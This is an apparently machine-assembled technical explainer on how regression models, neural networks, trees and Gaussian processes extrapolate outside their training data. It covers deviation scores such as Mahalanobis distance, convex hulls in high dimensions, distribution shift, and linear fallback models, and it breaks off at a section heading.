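# Extrapolation of learned models beyond their training data, and falling back to simpler models

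## Predicting outside the training data

Extrapolation is prediction for inputs outside the region that a model's training data cover. In *Improving predictions by nonlinear regression models from outlying input data*, Hsieh (2020) ran an air-pollution model on hours from a storm over Beijing in July 2012. Cumulative rainfall reached 223.0 mm, more than four times the 51.1 mm maximum in the training data, but the model still returned a pollution figure. A fitted model is a formula, so it gives a number for any input in the right format, and that number doesn't show whether the training data support the prediction.

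One proposed remedy is to use the complex, usually nonlinear model (the base model) for familiar inputs and a simpler prediction (the fallback), often a straight line, for the rest. Judging this proposal requires some background on how models learn from data and a definition of "unfamiliar", which is harder to give than it seems.

### Fitting a model

Regression is the estimation of a numerical outcome $y$ from inputs $x_1,\dots,x_d$, for instance pollution from rainfall, wind and temperature. A linear model gives each input one fixed slope:

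$$\hat y=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_dx_d$$

Ten more millimetres of rain then shift the prediction by the same amount on a dry day and in a flood. In a nonlinear model the effect of an input can depend on its own value and on the other inputs. Neural networks are the best-known example. The smallest useful kind, with one layer of $L$ hidden units, computes

$$\hat y=\beta_0+\sum_{i=1}^{L}\beta_i\,h(\mathbf w_i\cdot\mathbf x+b_i).$$

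Each unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant and passes the result through an activation function $h$. This is a fixed curve such as the sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which rises from 0 to 1 and flattens at both ends, or the ReLU $\max(0,z)$, which is zero for negative $z$ and equals $z$ for positive $z$. The model is nonlinear only because $h$ is, and with $h(z)=z$ the whole sum would reduce to the linear model above.

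Fitting means choosing the weights that make the mean squared error small on the training data, a set of $n$ inputs with known outcomes:

$$\text{MSE}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\hat y_i)^2$$

The modeller then measures the error again on test data, which was not used in the fitting. Under squared error, the best possible prediction for an input is the average outcome among all cases with that input. A network with enough data and units can get close to this average, but the usual theory behind that result assumes that training and test inputs come from the same source, the training distribution.

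Mean squared error measures a model's fit only at the training points. Two networks can therefore agree closely on every training point and diverge immediately beyond them, and the data provide no grounds for preferring either. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, attribute this problem to flexibility. A neural network makes almost no assumptions about the process behind the data, which is a strength between data points but leaves its predictions arbitrary beyond them. A linear model makes the strong assumption that the same linear relationship holds everywhere, which may be wrong.

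### What "outside the data" can mean

Under the simplest definition, an input is outside the training data if any of its variables is above the training maximum or below the training minimum for that variable, as was the case for the Beijing storm. A stricter definition uses the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the training points. In two dimensions, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. A new point is in the hull exactly when it is a weighted average of training points. A statistician may instead use density, and call an input unfamiliar if few or no training points lie near it, whether or not it is inside the hull.

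These definitions give different results even with two variables. Suppose a weather station records the temperature at dawn and noon for ten years. Dawn averages 10 °C and noon 18 °C, each with a standard deviation of 10 °C, and their correlation is 0.9. On the hottest day, it was 32 °C at dawn and 41 °C at noon.

| New day | Dawn, noon | Outside a variable's range | Outside the hull | Low density |
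|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm dawn, cold noon | 20 °C, 8 °C | no | yes | yes |
| April day, if the station ran only in January and July | 10 °C, 18 °C | no | no | yes |
| Slightly hotter than the record | 32.2 °C, 41.2 °C | yes | yes | about as low as at the record day |

On the day with the warm dawn and cold noon, each reading is ordinary but the combination is new. Such combinations are easy to miss because checking each column of the data separately doesn't reveal them. *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (Yousefzadeh and Cao, 2022) gives a medical example in which the patients in a training set are 25 to 60 years old, but the Hispanic patients among them are only 30 to 40. A model making a prediction for a 50-year-old Hispanic patient has to extrapolate, even though the training set includes plenty of data on 50-year-olds and on Hispanic patients. In some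 fields, every prediction of interest is of this type. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (Šola, Shen and Bühlmann, 2026) studies drug screens in which the training data record the effect of each drug alone and the task is to predict their combined effect.

The April day shows the opposite weakness. It lies midway between the January and July clusters, so it passes both the range check and the hull check, even though the station never recorded a day like it. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (2022) points out that the hull can contain many empty areas, especially when the variables are numerous and correlated. A prediction in such a gap counts as interpolation under the hull definition. It may well be safer than one past the edge, because data on both sides constrain the curve, but a flexible model's predictions can still vary widely between two clusters.

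### Mahalanobis distance

A deviation score measures how far an input lies from the training data. Straight-line distance is a poor choice because it ignores how the variables move together. By that measure, the day with a warm dawn and a cold noon (20 °C and 8 °C) and an ordinary summer day (20 °C and 28 °C) are both about 14 degrees from the average day.

The usual correction is the Mahalanobis distance,

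$$D_M(\mathbf x)=\sqrt{(\mathbf x-\boldsymbol\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\mathbf C^{-1}\,(\mathbf x-\boldsymbol\mu)},$$

where $\boldsymbol\mu$ is the mean of the training inputs and $\mathbf C$ their covariance matrix, the table of every variable's variance and every pair's covariance. With two variables the formula becomes easy to read. Write $z_1$ and $z_2$ for the number of standard deviations by which each value departs from its mean, and $\rho$ for the correlation:

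$$D_M^2=\frac{z_1^2-2\rho z_1z_2+z_2^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

On the summer day both readings are one standard deviation above average, so $D_M^2=(1-1.8+1)/0.19\approx1.05$ and the distance is about 1.03. On the odd day $z_1=1$ and $z_2=-1$, so the middle term changes sign, giving $D_M^2=(1+1.8+1)/0.19=20$ and a distance of about 4.47. If the temperatures followed a two-dimensional normal distribution, about 59% of days would lie farther out than the summer day, and about one in 22,000 would lie farther out than the odd day.

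In linear regression, the leverage of a training point measures how strongly its outcome pulls the fitted line towards it. *Identifying and characterizing extrapolation in multivariate response data* (Bartley, Hanks and colleagues, 2019) shows that leverage equals the squared Mahalanobis distance after rescaling and adding a constant. A linear fit therefore has the least support at inputs with a large Mahalanobis distance, and this also applies when the linear fit is the fallback.

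Mahalanobis distance treats the data as a single ellipse-shaped cloud. This is exactly right for normally distributed inputs, where equal distance means equal density, but it can fail badly for other shapes. If the station ran only in January and July, with equal numbers of days from each, the April day falls on the mean of the data and gets a distance of zero, which marks it as the most familiar input possible. Hsieh used the distance to identify unfamiliar inputs, with a cutoff at the 99th percentile of the training distances, and noted as a weakness that it may not suit non-normal data.

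### Why the convex hull fails with many variables

With two variables, most new points from the training distribution fall inside the hull of a large sample, but with a hundred, almost none do. This is because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional region lies close to its boundary. Cutting a margin of 5% off each side of a square leaves 81% of its area, while cutting the same margin off a 100-dimensional cube leaves $0.9^{100}$ of its volume, fewer than 3 parts in 100,000. A new point is therefore nearly always near the edge in some direction, and the sample would need points beyond it in all directions to enclose it.

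*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) builds on a theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points drawn uniformly from a $d$-dimensional ball. As $d$ grows, the chance that a new point lies inside the convex hull of $N$ others tends to 1 if $N$ exceeds $2^{d/2}/d$ and to 0 if $N$ is smaller. At $d=100$, the threshold is about eleven trillion points.

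Real data behave much the same way. Balestriero and colleagues took a million training images and 100,000 test images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs, and passed them through a trained image-recognition network that turns each picture into 512 numbers. When they kept 10 of those numbers, chosen at random, 90% of the test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 20 numbers the share was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%. Simulations in the same paper suggest that the problem would remain even if images varied in only a few underlying ways. The sample needed to keep new points inside the hull grows exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space that holds all the data, so even points along a one-dimensional curve need a very large sample if the curve bends through many dimensions.

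Tables of ordinary records have far fewer columns and show a milder form of the effect. Yousefzadeh and Cao found that 52% of test records were outside the hull in a standard census dataset on income, and 54% in a credit-risk dataset with 23 variables. In a set of veterans' health records, also with 23 variables, about 15% of test records were outside the hull even with 838,860 training records. The researchers had split that dataset at random into training and test parts, so the test records outside the hull came from the same distribution as the training records.

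The hull is therefore too strict a definition of unfamiliarity at its outer edge and too lenient in its gaps. A fallback that took over whenever an input left the hull would take over on practically every photograph, including the many that image classifiers handle very well. Yousefzadeh and Cao warn that a point outside the hull need not be out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning improbable or impossible under the training distribution. They still want systems to report how far outside the hull an input lies and in which variables. This is better than a yes or no, which doesn't distinguish a point just outside the hull from one far outside it.

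Density-based scores avoid this problem, but their scale can depend on the number of variables. With 100 uncorrelated variables, the average squared Mahalanobis distance of the training points from their mean is about 100, so a distance of 10 is ordinary, whereas it would be extraordinary with two variables. It therefore makes sense to compare a new point's distance with those of the training points.

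### New inputs and new relations

Everything so far concerns which inputs occur. A model can also fail because the outcome no longer depends on the inputs as it used to. The joint distribution of inputs $X$ and outcomes $Y$ splits into two factors,

$$P(X,Y)=P(Y\mid X)\,P(X),$$

and either can change. Covariate shift is a change in $P(X)$ while $P(Y\mid X)$ stays the same. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) has the example of a model that learns from cough recordings made in hospitals and then receives recordings from phone microphones. Concept shift, or concept drift, is a change in $P(Y\mid X)$. Suppose Beijing closes half its coal plants. The same rain and wind now go with cleaner air, and a model from before the closures will overpredict on perfectly ordinary days.

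A fallback fitted to old data addresses only covariate shift. After the plants close, the neural network and the straight line are both out of date, because both were fitted to the old relation. The switch would not trigger, because the deviation score is computed from the inputs, which still look normal. This is a serious limit in the field where the proposal arose. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), changes in the relation are prevalent in tabular data, where important variables are often missing, whereas changes in the inputs are more common in computer vision.

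Covariate shift and concept shift become hard to tell apart outside the old data. The support of a distribution is roughly the region where it can produce points, or more precisely the set of points whose every neighbourhood, however small, has positive probability. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that when new inputs fall outside the old support, the standard measure of concept shift has no definite value, because the old distribution does not determine $P(Y\mid X)$ there. For example, if the training data stop at 51.1 mm of rainfall, we cannot tell whether the relation between rainfall and the output has changed at 223 mm. The paper instead compares each new input mainly with nearby old ones, which gives a definite value but assumes that neighbours are comparable.

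### Extrapolation error

To compare models outside their data one needs a measure of how wrong they are there. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, supply one. Let $g$ be the true function, $f$ the fitted model, $\mathcal D$ the support of the training distribution and $\mathcal X$ the larger set of inputs of interest. Choose a distribution $\mathcal P$ over the inputs in $\mathcal X$ that lie outside $\mathcal D$, and a loss $\ell$ such as the squared difference. The extrapolation error of $f$ is the expected loss

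$$\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal P}\big[\ell(f(x),g(x))\big].$$

Suppose the truth is $g(x)=x^2$ and the training inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The best straight-line fit is $f(x)=x-\tfrac16$, with a mean squared error of about 0.006, so the line looks excellent on test data from the same interval. If $\mathcal P$ is spread evenly from 1 to 2, the extrapolation error is about 1.34, some 240 times as large. From 2 to 3, it is about 17.3. Because the extrapolation error depends on the inputs, a claim that one model extrapolates better than another is incomplete without specifying which inputs it covers.

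The definition also depends on the support, which can be far larger than the region any sample covers. The support of a normal distribution is the whole number line, so under a normal model of rainfall or temperature, no value would count as extrapolation, however extreme. Engelke and colleagues therefore prefer to define extrapolation relative to the available data, so that a region with few or no observations counts even if it lies within the support. Applied researchers have to do something similar. They set aside real observations from a thinly covered region, fit the models without them, and use the average loss on those observations as the estimate.

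## How different models behave beyond their data

Far from the training data, a model's predictions depend mainly on the form of its equation. Modellers know that form before fitting, so for most common model families they can already work out how the model will behave at extreme inputs.

### Polynomials, trees and Gaussian processes

A polynomial regression fits $\hat y=c_0+c_1x+\dots+c_kx^k$. For large $x$ the highest power outgrows the others, so the prediction goes to plus or minus infinity, depending on the sign of $c_k$. The data often determine $c_k$ poorly, because the other terms can compensate for a change in it inside the data range. For example, the tenth Chebyshev polynomial stays between −1 and 1 for $x$ between −1 and 1, but equals 7,563.5 at $x=1.5$. Two degree-ten fits that never differ by more than 0.01 on that interval can therefore differ by 75 at $x=1.5$. Rocha, Dutra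 and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, note that a high-degree polynomial can fit its training region almost to the limit of computer arithmetic and still diverge beyond it.

Trees do the opposite and give a constant continuation, meaning a prediction that stops changing outside the data. A regression tree sorts cases with yes-or-no questions such as "is rainfall above 40 mm?" and predicts the average outcome of the training cases in the same group. A threshold above the largest training value would separate nothing, so the tree has none there. If its last rainfall threshold is 40 mm, it gives the same prediction for 45 mm and 223 mm when the other inputs are equal. A random forest averages many such trees, so its predictions also stay constant, which Hsieh calls "somewhat unrealistic". Because a forest only averages outcomes from its training data, it can't produce an absurd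 value, though this also prevents it from following a trend past the highest training outcome.

A Gaussian process starts from a prior mean $m(x)$, which is the modeller's guess before seeing data, and a kernel $k(x,x')$, which sets how closely the outcomes at two inputs should resemble each other. Its prediction is

$$\hat y(x)=m(x)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i\,k(x,x_i),$$

where the fitting determines the weights $a_i$. Popular kernels such as $\exp(-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/2\ell^2)$ shrink to zero with distance. The sum then vanishes far from the data and the prediction returns to the prior mean. With a single noise-free training point whose outcome is 5 above the prior mean, the prediction is 3.03 above it at distance $\ell$, 0.68 at $2\ell$ and 0.06 at $3\ell$.

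Whether a Gaussian process returns to its prior mean away from the data depends on its kernel, however. The kernel $x\cdot x'$ grows with the inputs, and a Gaussian process that uses it is a linear regression, whose predictions continue in a straight line indefinitely. Very wide neural networks also predict with a weighted sum of kernel values, and their kernel also grows with the inputs.

### Networks with one hidden layer

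The output of a one-layer network is a weighted sum of activation functions, so its shape far from the data depends on how those functions behave at large positive and negative inputs. Hsieh compares three activation functions. Sigmoid units approach 0 or 1, so the output levels off. Radial basis units, $h(z)=e^{-z^2}$, approach zero, and so does the output if the network has no constant term. Softplus units, $h(z)=\log(1+e^z)$, are a smooth version of the ReLU and make the output linear.

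Hsieh drew 100 noisy training points from $y=x+0.2x^2$ and fitted an ensemble of 100 networks with each of three activation functions. The three averaged predictions are very similar within the range of the data but quite different outside it. The choice of activation function, which modellers usually make for other reasons, therefore determines what the model predicts outside the data.

A model with bounded output can still move far from its predictions at the edge of the training data. Rocha and colleagues fitted a sigmoid network with 64 units to $y=x^2$ between −3 and 3, where $y$ never exceeds 9. Outside that range, the prediction kept climbing, then levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. This happens because the units reach their limits one by one, and each plateau is the sum of their contributions at those limits.

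Deeper networks follow the same basic pattern. In *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020) prove that, as the input moves outward in any direction, a ReLU network of any fixed depth approaches a linear function, and a network with tanh units (a sigmoid rescaled to run from −1 to 1) approaches a constant. Their proof uses only the activation function's behaviour at very large positive and negative values, so they extend it to variants such as leaky ReLU and Swish. None of these networks can therefore continue a repeating pattern such as a sine wave indefinitely, however well they fit it within the data.

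### ReLU networks become linear

The built-in behaviour of ReLU networks is close to the proposed fallback. Each ReLU unit bends only at its switching point, so the network divides the input space into a finite number of regions and is linear in each. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that a ray from the origin eventually enters a region it never leaves, and from there the prediction along the ray is a straight line. For a network fitted to $y=x^2$ between −3 and 3, the line beyond $x=3$ is typically about $6x-9$, which continues the curve's slope at that edge. At $x=6$ it gives 27 where the true value is 36, and at $x=30$ it gives 171 where the true value is 900.

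This argument doesn't show how far away the last switching point is, so a network's output could still bend many times just outside its training data. Xu and colleagues rule that out for very wide networks, using a description of training called the neural tangent kernel (NTK).

Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. Write $f(\theta,x)$ for the output at input $x$ with weights $\theta$. A step that corrects the prediction at a training input $x'$ also shifts the prediction at every other input $x$, in proportion to

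$$K(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(\theta,x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(\theta,x').$$

Each gradient lists how sensitive the output is to each weight. If the predictions for two inputs depend on the same weights in the same way, $K$ is large, and correcting one prediction also changes the other. In a linear model $f=\theta\cdot x$, the sensitivities are the inputs, so $K(x,x')=x\cdot x'$.

$K$ normally changes as the weights change. In a very wide network, though, each weight has to move so little that $K$ stays practically fixed, and in the limit of infinite width this fixed function is the NTK. The trained network then has an explicit formula,

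$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i\,K(x,x_i),$$

with the weights $a_i$ chosen so that the formula reproduces every training outcome. This is the prediction of a Gaussian process with prior mean zero and no noise. The difference lies in the kernel, which for ReLU networks grows with the size of the input.

The theorem of Xu and colleagues concerns a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on squared error in the "NTK regime": infinite width, random starting weights of a suitable scale and infinitely small training steps. For any direction $\mathbf v$ and any $h>0$,

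$$f\big((t+h)\mathbf v\big)-f(t\mathbf v)\;\to\;\beta_{\mathbf v}h\quad\text{as }t\to\infty,$$

and the slope comes within $\epsilon$ of its final value $\beta_{\mathbf v}$ once $t$ is of order $1/\epsilon$. In other words, the error in the slope shrinks at the rate $O(1/t)$, so going ten times as far out cuts the bound on it by a factor of ten. The final slope depends on the direction as well as on the training data. Outside its data the network is thus a collection of straight rays with different slopes, whereas a linear regression is a single flat surface.

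The rate follows from where the hidden units switch on or off. Along the ray $t\mathbf v$, with $\mathbf v$ of length 1, a hidden unit has input $t\,\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf v+b$ and switches at $t=-b/(\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf v)$. If the weights and $b$ come from the same normal distribution, the share of units that switch beyond distance $t$ is $\arctan(1/t)/\pi$, which is 25% at $t=1$, about 3% at $t=10$ and 0.3% at $t=100$. In an infinitely wide network, training barely changes the weights, so the same shares hold afterward, and the prediction straightens as fewer units are left to switch.

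Guo, He and Morel (2026) point out in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* that the equivalence with a fixed kernel breaks down at finite width, and all real networks have finite width. The best practical networks far outperform their fixed-kernel counterparts, which suggests that their kernels change substantially during training. The theorem therefore doesn't cover them, and whether they also straighten quickly has to be tested by experiment.

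Xu and colleagues ran that experiment on more than 2,000 combinations of dataset and training settings, using networks with two or four layers and 64 to 512 units per layer. For each trained network, they drew 5,000 random directions. Along each direction, they took about 100 predictions, from the edge of the training region to ten times its range farther out, and fitted a straight line to them. They measured the fit by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the predictions that the line accounts for. According to the paper's main text, $R^2$ was above 0.99 in all cases, but the appendix gives the more careful figure of over 96% of cases.

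An $R^2$ above 0.99 is strong support for linearity, though the threshold is less strict than it sounds. A straight line fitted between 1 and 11 times the training radius would have an $R^2$ of about 0.96 for a parabola through the origin and about 0.98 for a square-root curve. The threshold excludes both, but a function that meets it could still bend somewhat just past the edge of the training data, where most unfamiliar inputs are likely to lie.

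### When the straight line is the right one

If the true relation is linear, a ReLU network has the right form outside its data but may have the wrong slope. Xu and colleagues give two conditions under which the slope is right, both for networks with one hidden layer in the NTK regime. The first is that the training set contains $d$ mutually perpendicular inputs and their negatives, where $d$ is the number of variables. These $2d$ examples are enough for the network to reproduce the linear function everywhere. They confirmed this on 100 training sets by computing the infinitely wide network's output directly, and found no test error beyond rounding.

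The second condition is more practical. The support of the training distribution must contain a connected set that intersects every ray from the origin. The prediction then converges to the true linear function as the number of training examples grows. Linear regression needs a weaker condition, since any $d$ linearly independent inputs determine a linear function through the origin.

A one-variable case shows what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose all training inputs are positive and the hidden units have no offsets $b$. Units with negative weights output zero on every training example, so gradient descent never adjusts them, and the predictions for negative inputs stay as the random starting weights set them. In the paper's experiments, with up to 32 variables and 10,000 training examples, errors were much larger when the researchers restricted some variables to only positive or only negative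 values, or held one fixed at 0.1.

Raw environmental data often violate the condition because rainfall, wind speed and pollutant concentrations are never negative. Subtracting each variable's mean, a common step before training, usually fixes this by moving the origin into the middle of the data. It does not add combinations that never occurred, such as a warm dawn followed by a cold noon.

Xu and colleagues trained networks to learn nonlinear functions from 20,000 points in a small region around the origin, then tested them on regions up to 20 times as wide. The networks failed on quadratic functions, sums of cosines and sums of square roots. All three keep changing slope along a ray from the origin, as the quadratic steepens, the cosine oscillates and the square root flattens. The networks could succeed on $|x_1|+\dots+|x_d|$, which is nonlinear but straight along every such ray, though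 this depended more on the training settings.

According to Rocha and colleagues, a model extrapolates accurately only if its architecture can represent the true function exactly and the data reveal which of the representable functions it is. A ReLU network trained across the corner of $|x|$ extrapolates the function with almost no error. The same network could represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but if trained on only three teeth, it would not produce the other forty-seven.

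Other activation functions let a network extrapolate different targets, but not many more. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, tanh networks extrapolated tanh functions well if the training range was wide enough, but did poorly on other targets. Two-layer networks with the activation $h(z)=z^2$ extrapolated quadratics. Networks with four layers failed to do so because repeated squaring produces higher powers, which gives the network the same weakness as a high-degree polynomial.

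### Near the origin, and with smoother activations

The linearity theorem of Xu and colleagues applies to inputs much farther from the origin than the training data. Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, considers the reverse, where all the training data lie very far away in one direction and the new input is near the origin. The two cases differ because the NTK depends on where the origin is as well as on the distance between inputs. Near the origin, many units switch within a short distance, and Kim proves that the prediction of a very wide network with one hidden layer becomes quadratic there, although the quadratic term vanishes in some directions. This could matter if a modeller forgot to centre a variable such as air pressure in hectopascals, whose values all lie near 1,000.

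A more common departure from the theorem's setting is the activation function. Many transformers, the architecture behind current language models, use the GELU, $h(z)=z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Rocha and colleagues found that a GELU network normally diverges on both sides, even though a single GELU unit is flat on the left and rises linearly on the right. Their network of 64 units, fitted to $y=x^2$ between −3 and 3, had 34 units with positive input weights, which produced a final slope of 5.50 on the right, and 30 with negative input weights, which produced a final slope of −5.93 on the left.

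Of 15 networks of various widths, 14 behaved like this. In the other, every input weight had ended up positive, so its left side levelled off. The finding is less surprising than the paper suggests, because a ReLU unit is also flat on one side, and the argument of Ziyin and colleagues covers any continuous activation function that approaches the ReLU at both ends, as the GELU does. The measurements also show that both final slopes are usually far from zero.

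The table compares model families on this task, giving predictions at $x=200$ for models fitted to $y=x^2$ between −3 and 3. Rocha and colleagues measured the GELU value and the sigmoid plateaus, and the other rows follow from the formulas above.

| Model | Prediction at $x=200$ (true value 40,000) |
|---|---|
| Quadratic polynomial | 40,000 |
| ReLU network that continues the slope at the edge | about 1,190 |
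| GELU network | about 1,100 |
| Sigmoid network | about 20 to 23 |
| Regression tree or random forest | at most 9 |
| Gaussian process with prior mean zero and a fading kernel | 0 |

The polynomial is more accurate here because the true relationship happens to be quadratic. If the true outcome had levelled off at 9, the tree's prediction would have been right and the polynomial's would have been off by almost 40,000.

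### Classifiers that grow more certain

A classifier computes a score $f_k(x)$ for each of $K$ classes and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, $e^{f_k(x)}/\sum_r e^{f_r(x)}$. In a ReLU network, the scores and the gaps between them grow linearly far from the data. If there are two classes and the gap between their scores is 0.1 times the distance, the confidence in the leading class is 73% at distance 10 and 99.995% at distance 100.

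Hein and colleagues prove that as an input moves away from the training data in almost any direction, a ReLU network's confidence in some class tends to 1. The proof assumes that no two classes have scores with exactly the same slopes in an outer region, and such a tie is unlikely in a normally trained network. Rescaling the scores by a constant doesn't help, and neither does rejecting inputs with low confidence, since the distant inputs have high confidence. A radial basis classifier does better because its units respond to the distance from particular training points. Far from those points, all scores fade and each of the $K$ classes gets a probability near $1/K$.

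The proof requires inputs that can grow without limit. Rainfall comes close enough to meeting this condition, but pixel brightness lies between 0 and 1, and Hein and colleagues state that their theorem does not apply directly to images.

### Networks that drift towards a constant

On images, experiments have in fact turned up something close to the opposite. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, report that networks with high-dimensional inputs tend towards one fixed prediction as the inputs become less familiar. That prediction is often close to the optimal constant solution, the single output that minimises the training loss when the input is ignored:

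$$f^*=\arg\min_{f}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal L(f,y_i).$$

Under squared error, this is the average training outcome. For a classifier trained in the usual way, it is the frequency of each class, so each of ten equally common classes gets 10%. For a network that predicts a mean and a spread, it is the mean and spread of all the training outcomes.

Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets: two large photograph collections, pictures of office and household objects, two sets grouped by subtypes of animals and objects, skin lesions, faces and Amazon reviews. The unfamiliar inputs included sketches in place of photographs, blurred faces, and skin images from patients in other countries. They trained convolutional networks on the images and a transformer on the text, using three loss functions.

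To measure unfamiliarity, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell a new dataset from the training data. The OOD score is the classifier's average confidence that inputs from the new dataset are new. It is 0.5 if the two datasets look alike and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly. As the score rose, the predictions moved closer to the optimal constant solution, and this trend was fairly consistent across datasets and losses. Networks that predicted a spread gave wider spreads on less familiar inputs, so the outputs were not just shrinking towards zero.

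The inventors of the OOD score point out that it compares whole datasets, so a set that contains only one familiar type of input can score high. For example, a test set of only black cats would be easy to tell apart from training photographs of many animals, even though each picture is ordinary. The measured distance from the constant is also informative only if the datasets have similar distributions of outcomes.

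In the proposed mechanism, a trained layer responds strongly to only a few of the many directions its input could take. Familiar inputs produce features, the intermediate values inside the network, that lie largely along those directions, while unfamiliar inputs produce features that lie partly outside them. This can greatly weaken the signal. For example, any given ten-dimensional subspace captures on average only 2% of the squared length of a random vector with 512 entries. The signal weakens further at each layer until the fixed bias terms dominate the output.

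Those offsets must also add up to roughly the optimal constant solution. Kang and colleagues checked this by setting the features at a late layer to zero and computing the rest of the network, which gave an output close to that solution. Their theory only partly explains why. In a simplified two-class network, the final bias is proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training points nearest the decision boundary, so it reflects the overall class frequencies only if those points have a representative mix of labels.

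This pattern has exceptions, but they are consistent with the mechanism, because an unfamiliar input can still activate the few directions to which a network responds. Adversarial images, which an attacker alters slightly to cause errors, produced larger features than normal images and predictions farther from the constant. The predictions of a network that estimates age from faces moved towards the constant when the researchers blurred the pictures, but away from it when they added speckled noise. The network predicted higher ages for noisier faces, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

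### The constant as a cautious default

Since the optimal constant solution depends on the loss, a designer can choose the loss so that the constant is a safe action. Kang and colleagues demonstrate this with image classifiers that may abstain. A correct answer gets a reward of +1, a wrong one −4 and abstaining 0. They trained a network to predict the reward of each option for each picture, and chose the option with the highest predicted reward. Naming a class has a positive expected reward only if $p-4(1-p)>0$, where $p$ is the probability that the class is right, so the network should abstain when $p$ is below 80%.

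Consider the case where a network predicts the reward for each action, and naming the correct class earns 1, naming a wrong class earns −4, and abstaining earns 0. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any particular class is $0.1\times1+0.9\times(-4)=-3.5$. If the network's predictions drift towards these averages on unfamiliar inputs, it abstains without needing an explicit test for unfamiliarity. An ordinary classifier's predictions drift towards the class frequencies instead, and it still names a class because its training labels never include "abstain".

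On four datasets, the two approaches earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the reward-predicting network's advantage grew as the images became less familiar. It also came fairly close to a benchmark whose threshold was set using the unfamiliar data. Kang and colleagues do not present it as the best available method for abstaining. The experiment is relevant here because it turns a side effect of training into a deliberate fallback.

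### Why both results can hold

Rocha and colleagues attribute the difference between the linear and the constant results to the type of network. Softmax probabilities cannot exceed 1, and normalisation layers rescale the values inside a network, which stops those values from growing. A plain regression network with few inputs has no such limits. This explanation is only partial, because Hein and colleagues proved that a bounded probability can still approach 1 rather than the class frequencies, and Kang and colleagues also found shrinking features in networks without normalisation layers.

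How an input differs from the training data matters at least as much. The linearity theorem covers inputs that grow longer in a fixed direction. Kang and colleagues mostly changed the content of images whose pixel values stayed in the normal range, which changes an input's direction but leaves its length about the same.

One network can show both behaviours. A ReLU network without bias terms satisfies $f(cx)=c\,f(x)$ for every positive $c$. Suppose a familiar input of length 1 gives an output of 1, and an unfamiliar input of the same length gives 0.02 because its features fall outside the directions the layers respond to. The second output is close to the constant, which here is zero. Scaling the unfamiliar input to 50 times its length raises the output to 1, and the output continues to grow linearly with further scaling.

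The linear result is the better guide for a model with a few unbounded inputs, such as the one for Beijing's air, because a record storm differs from earlier storms mainly in size. The constant result is the better guide for photographs. Tables with dozens of variables lie in between, because an input can be new both in size, like the storm, and in the way a photograph can be. Kang and colleagues say they cannot yet characterise when a network will drift to the constant, or how far.

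### The fallback a model already has

Many complex models therefore have a simple fallback even if nobody adds one. A random forest keeps predicting its last value, a ReLU regression network extrapolates in straight lines, and an image network's predictions often move towards the training average. In a Gaussian process, the modeller chooses the fallback explicitly by specifying the prior mean. In most of the other cases, the fallback is a by-product of choosing an architecture and loss to fit the training data.

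The effect of switching to a simpler model depends on the original model. For a ReLU network with few inputs, the switch mostly replaces one straight line with another, so any gain has to come from a better slope or an earlier switch. For a forest, it replaces a constant with a trend, which is a larger and riskier change.

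## Replacing a nonlinear model with a linear one on unfamiliar inputs

The advice to use a straight line outside the data can mean two things. In a global linear fit, the modeller fits an ordinary linear regression to all the training data and switches to it for unfamiliar inputs. In linear continuation, the modeller keeps the nonlinear model, measures its slope near the edge of the data and extends the prediction outward along that slope.

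Suppose a nonlinear model has learned $y=x^2$ perfectly from inputs spread evenly between 0 and 3. The global linear fit to the same data is $3x-1.5$, and the linear continuation is $6x-9$.

| | At the edge, $x=3$ | Outside, $x=6$ |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear fit | 7.5 | 16.5 |
| Linear continuation | 9 | 27 |
| Truth, if the curve stays quadratic | 9 | 36 |
| Truth, if the curve levels off at the edge | 9 | 9 |

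The continuation is closer if the curve keeps steepening, and the global fit is closer if the curve levels off. The continuation also joins the nonlinear model smoothly, whereas switching to the global fit makes the prediction drop abruptly from 9 to 7.5 at the edge.

A global linear fit and a slope taken at the edge of the data also differ in how much data supports them. The global fit uses every training point. With 1,000 training points and a correct linear form, the standard error of its prediction at a Mahalanobis distance of 20 is only about 0.63 times the standard deviation of the noise, so if a global fit goes badly wrong far out, the relation probably isn't linear. The slope at the edge depends much more on the few points nearby. With evenly spread inputs, a line fitted to only the top tenth of the range has a slope about 32 times as uncertain as a line fitted to all of it. A neural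 network's slope at the edge depends less on nearby points than that line's does, because distant points also shape the network's curve, but the dependence grows as the network becomes more flexible.

### Why nonlinear models barely beat linear ones

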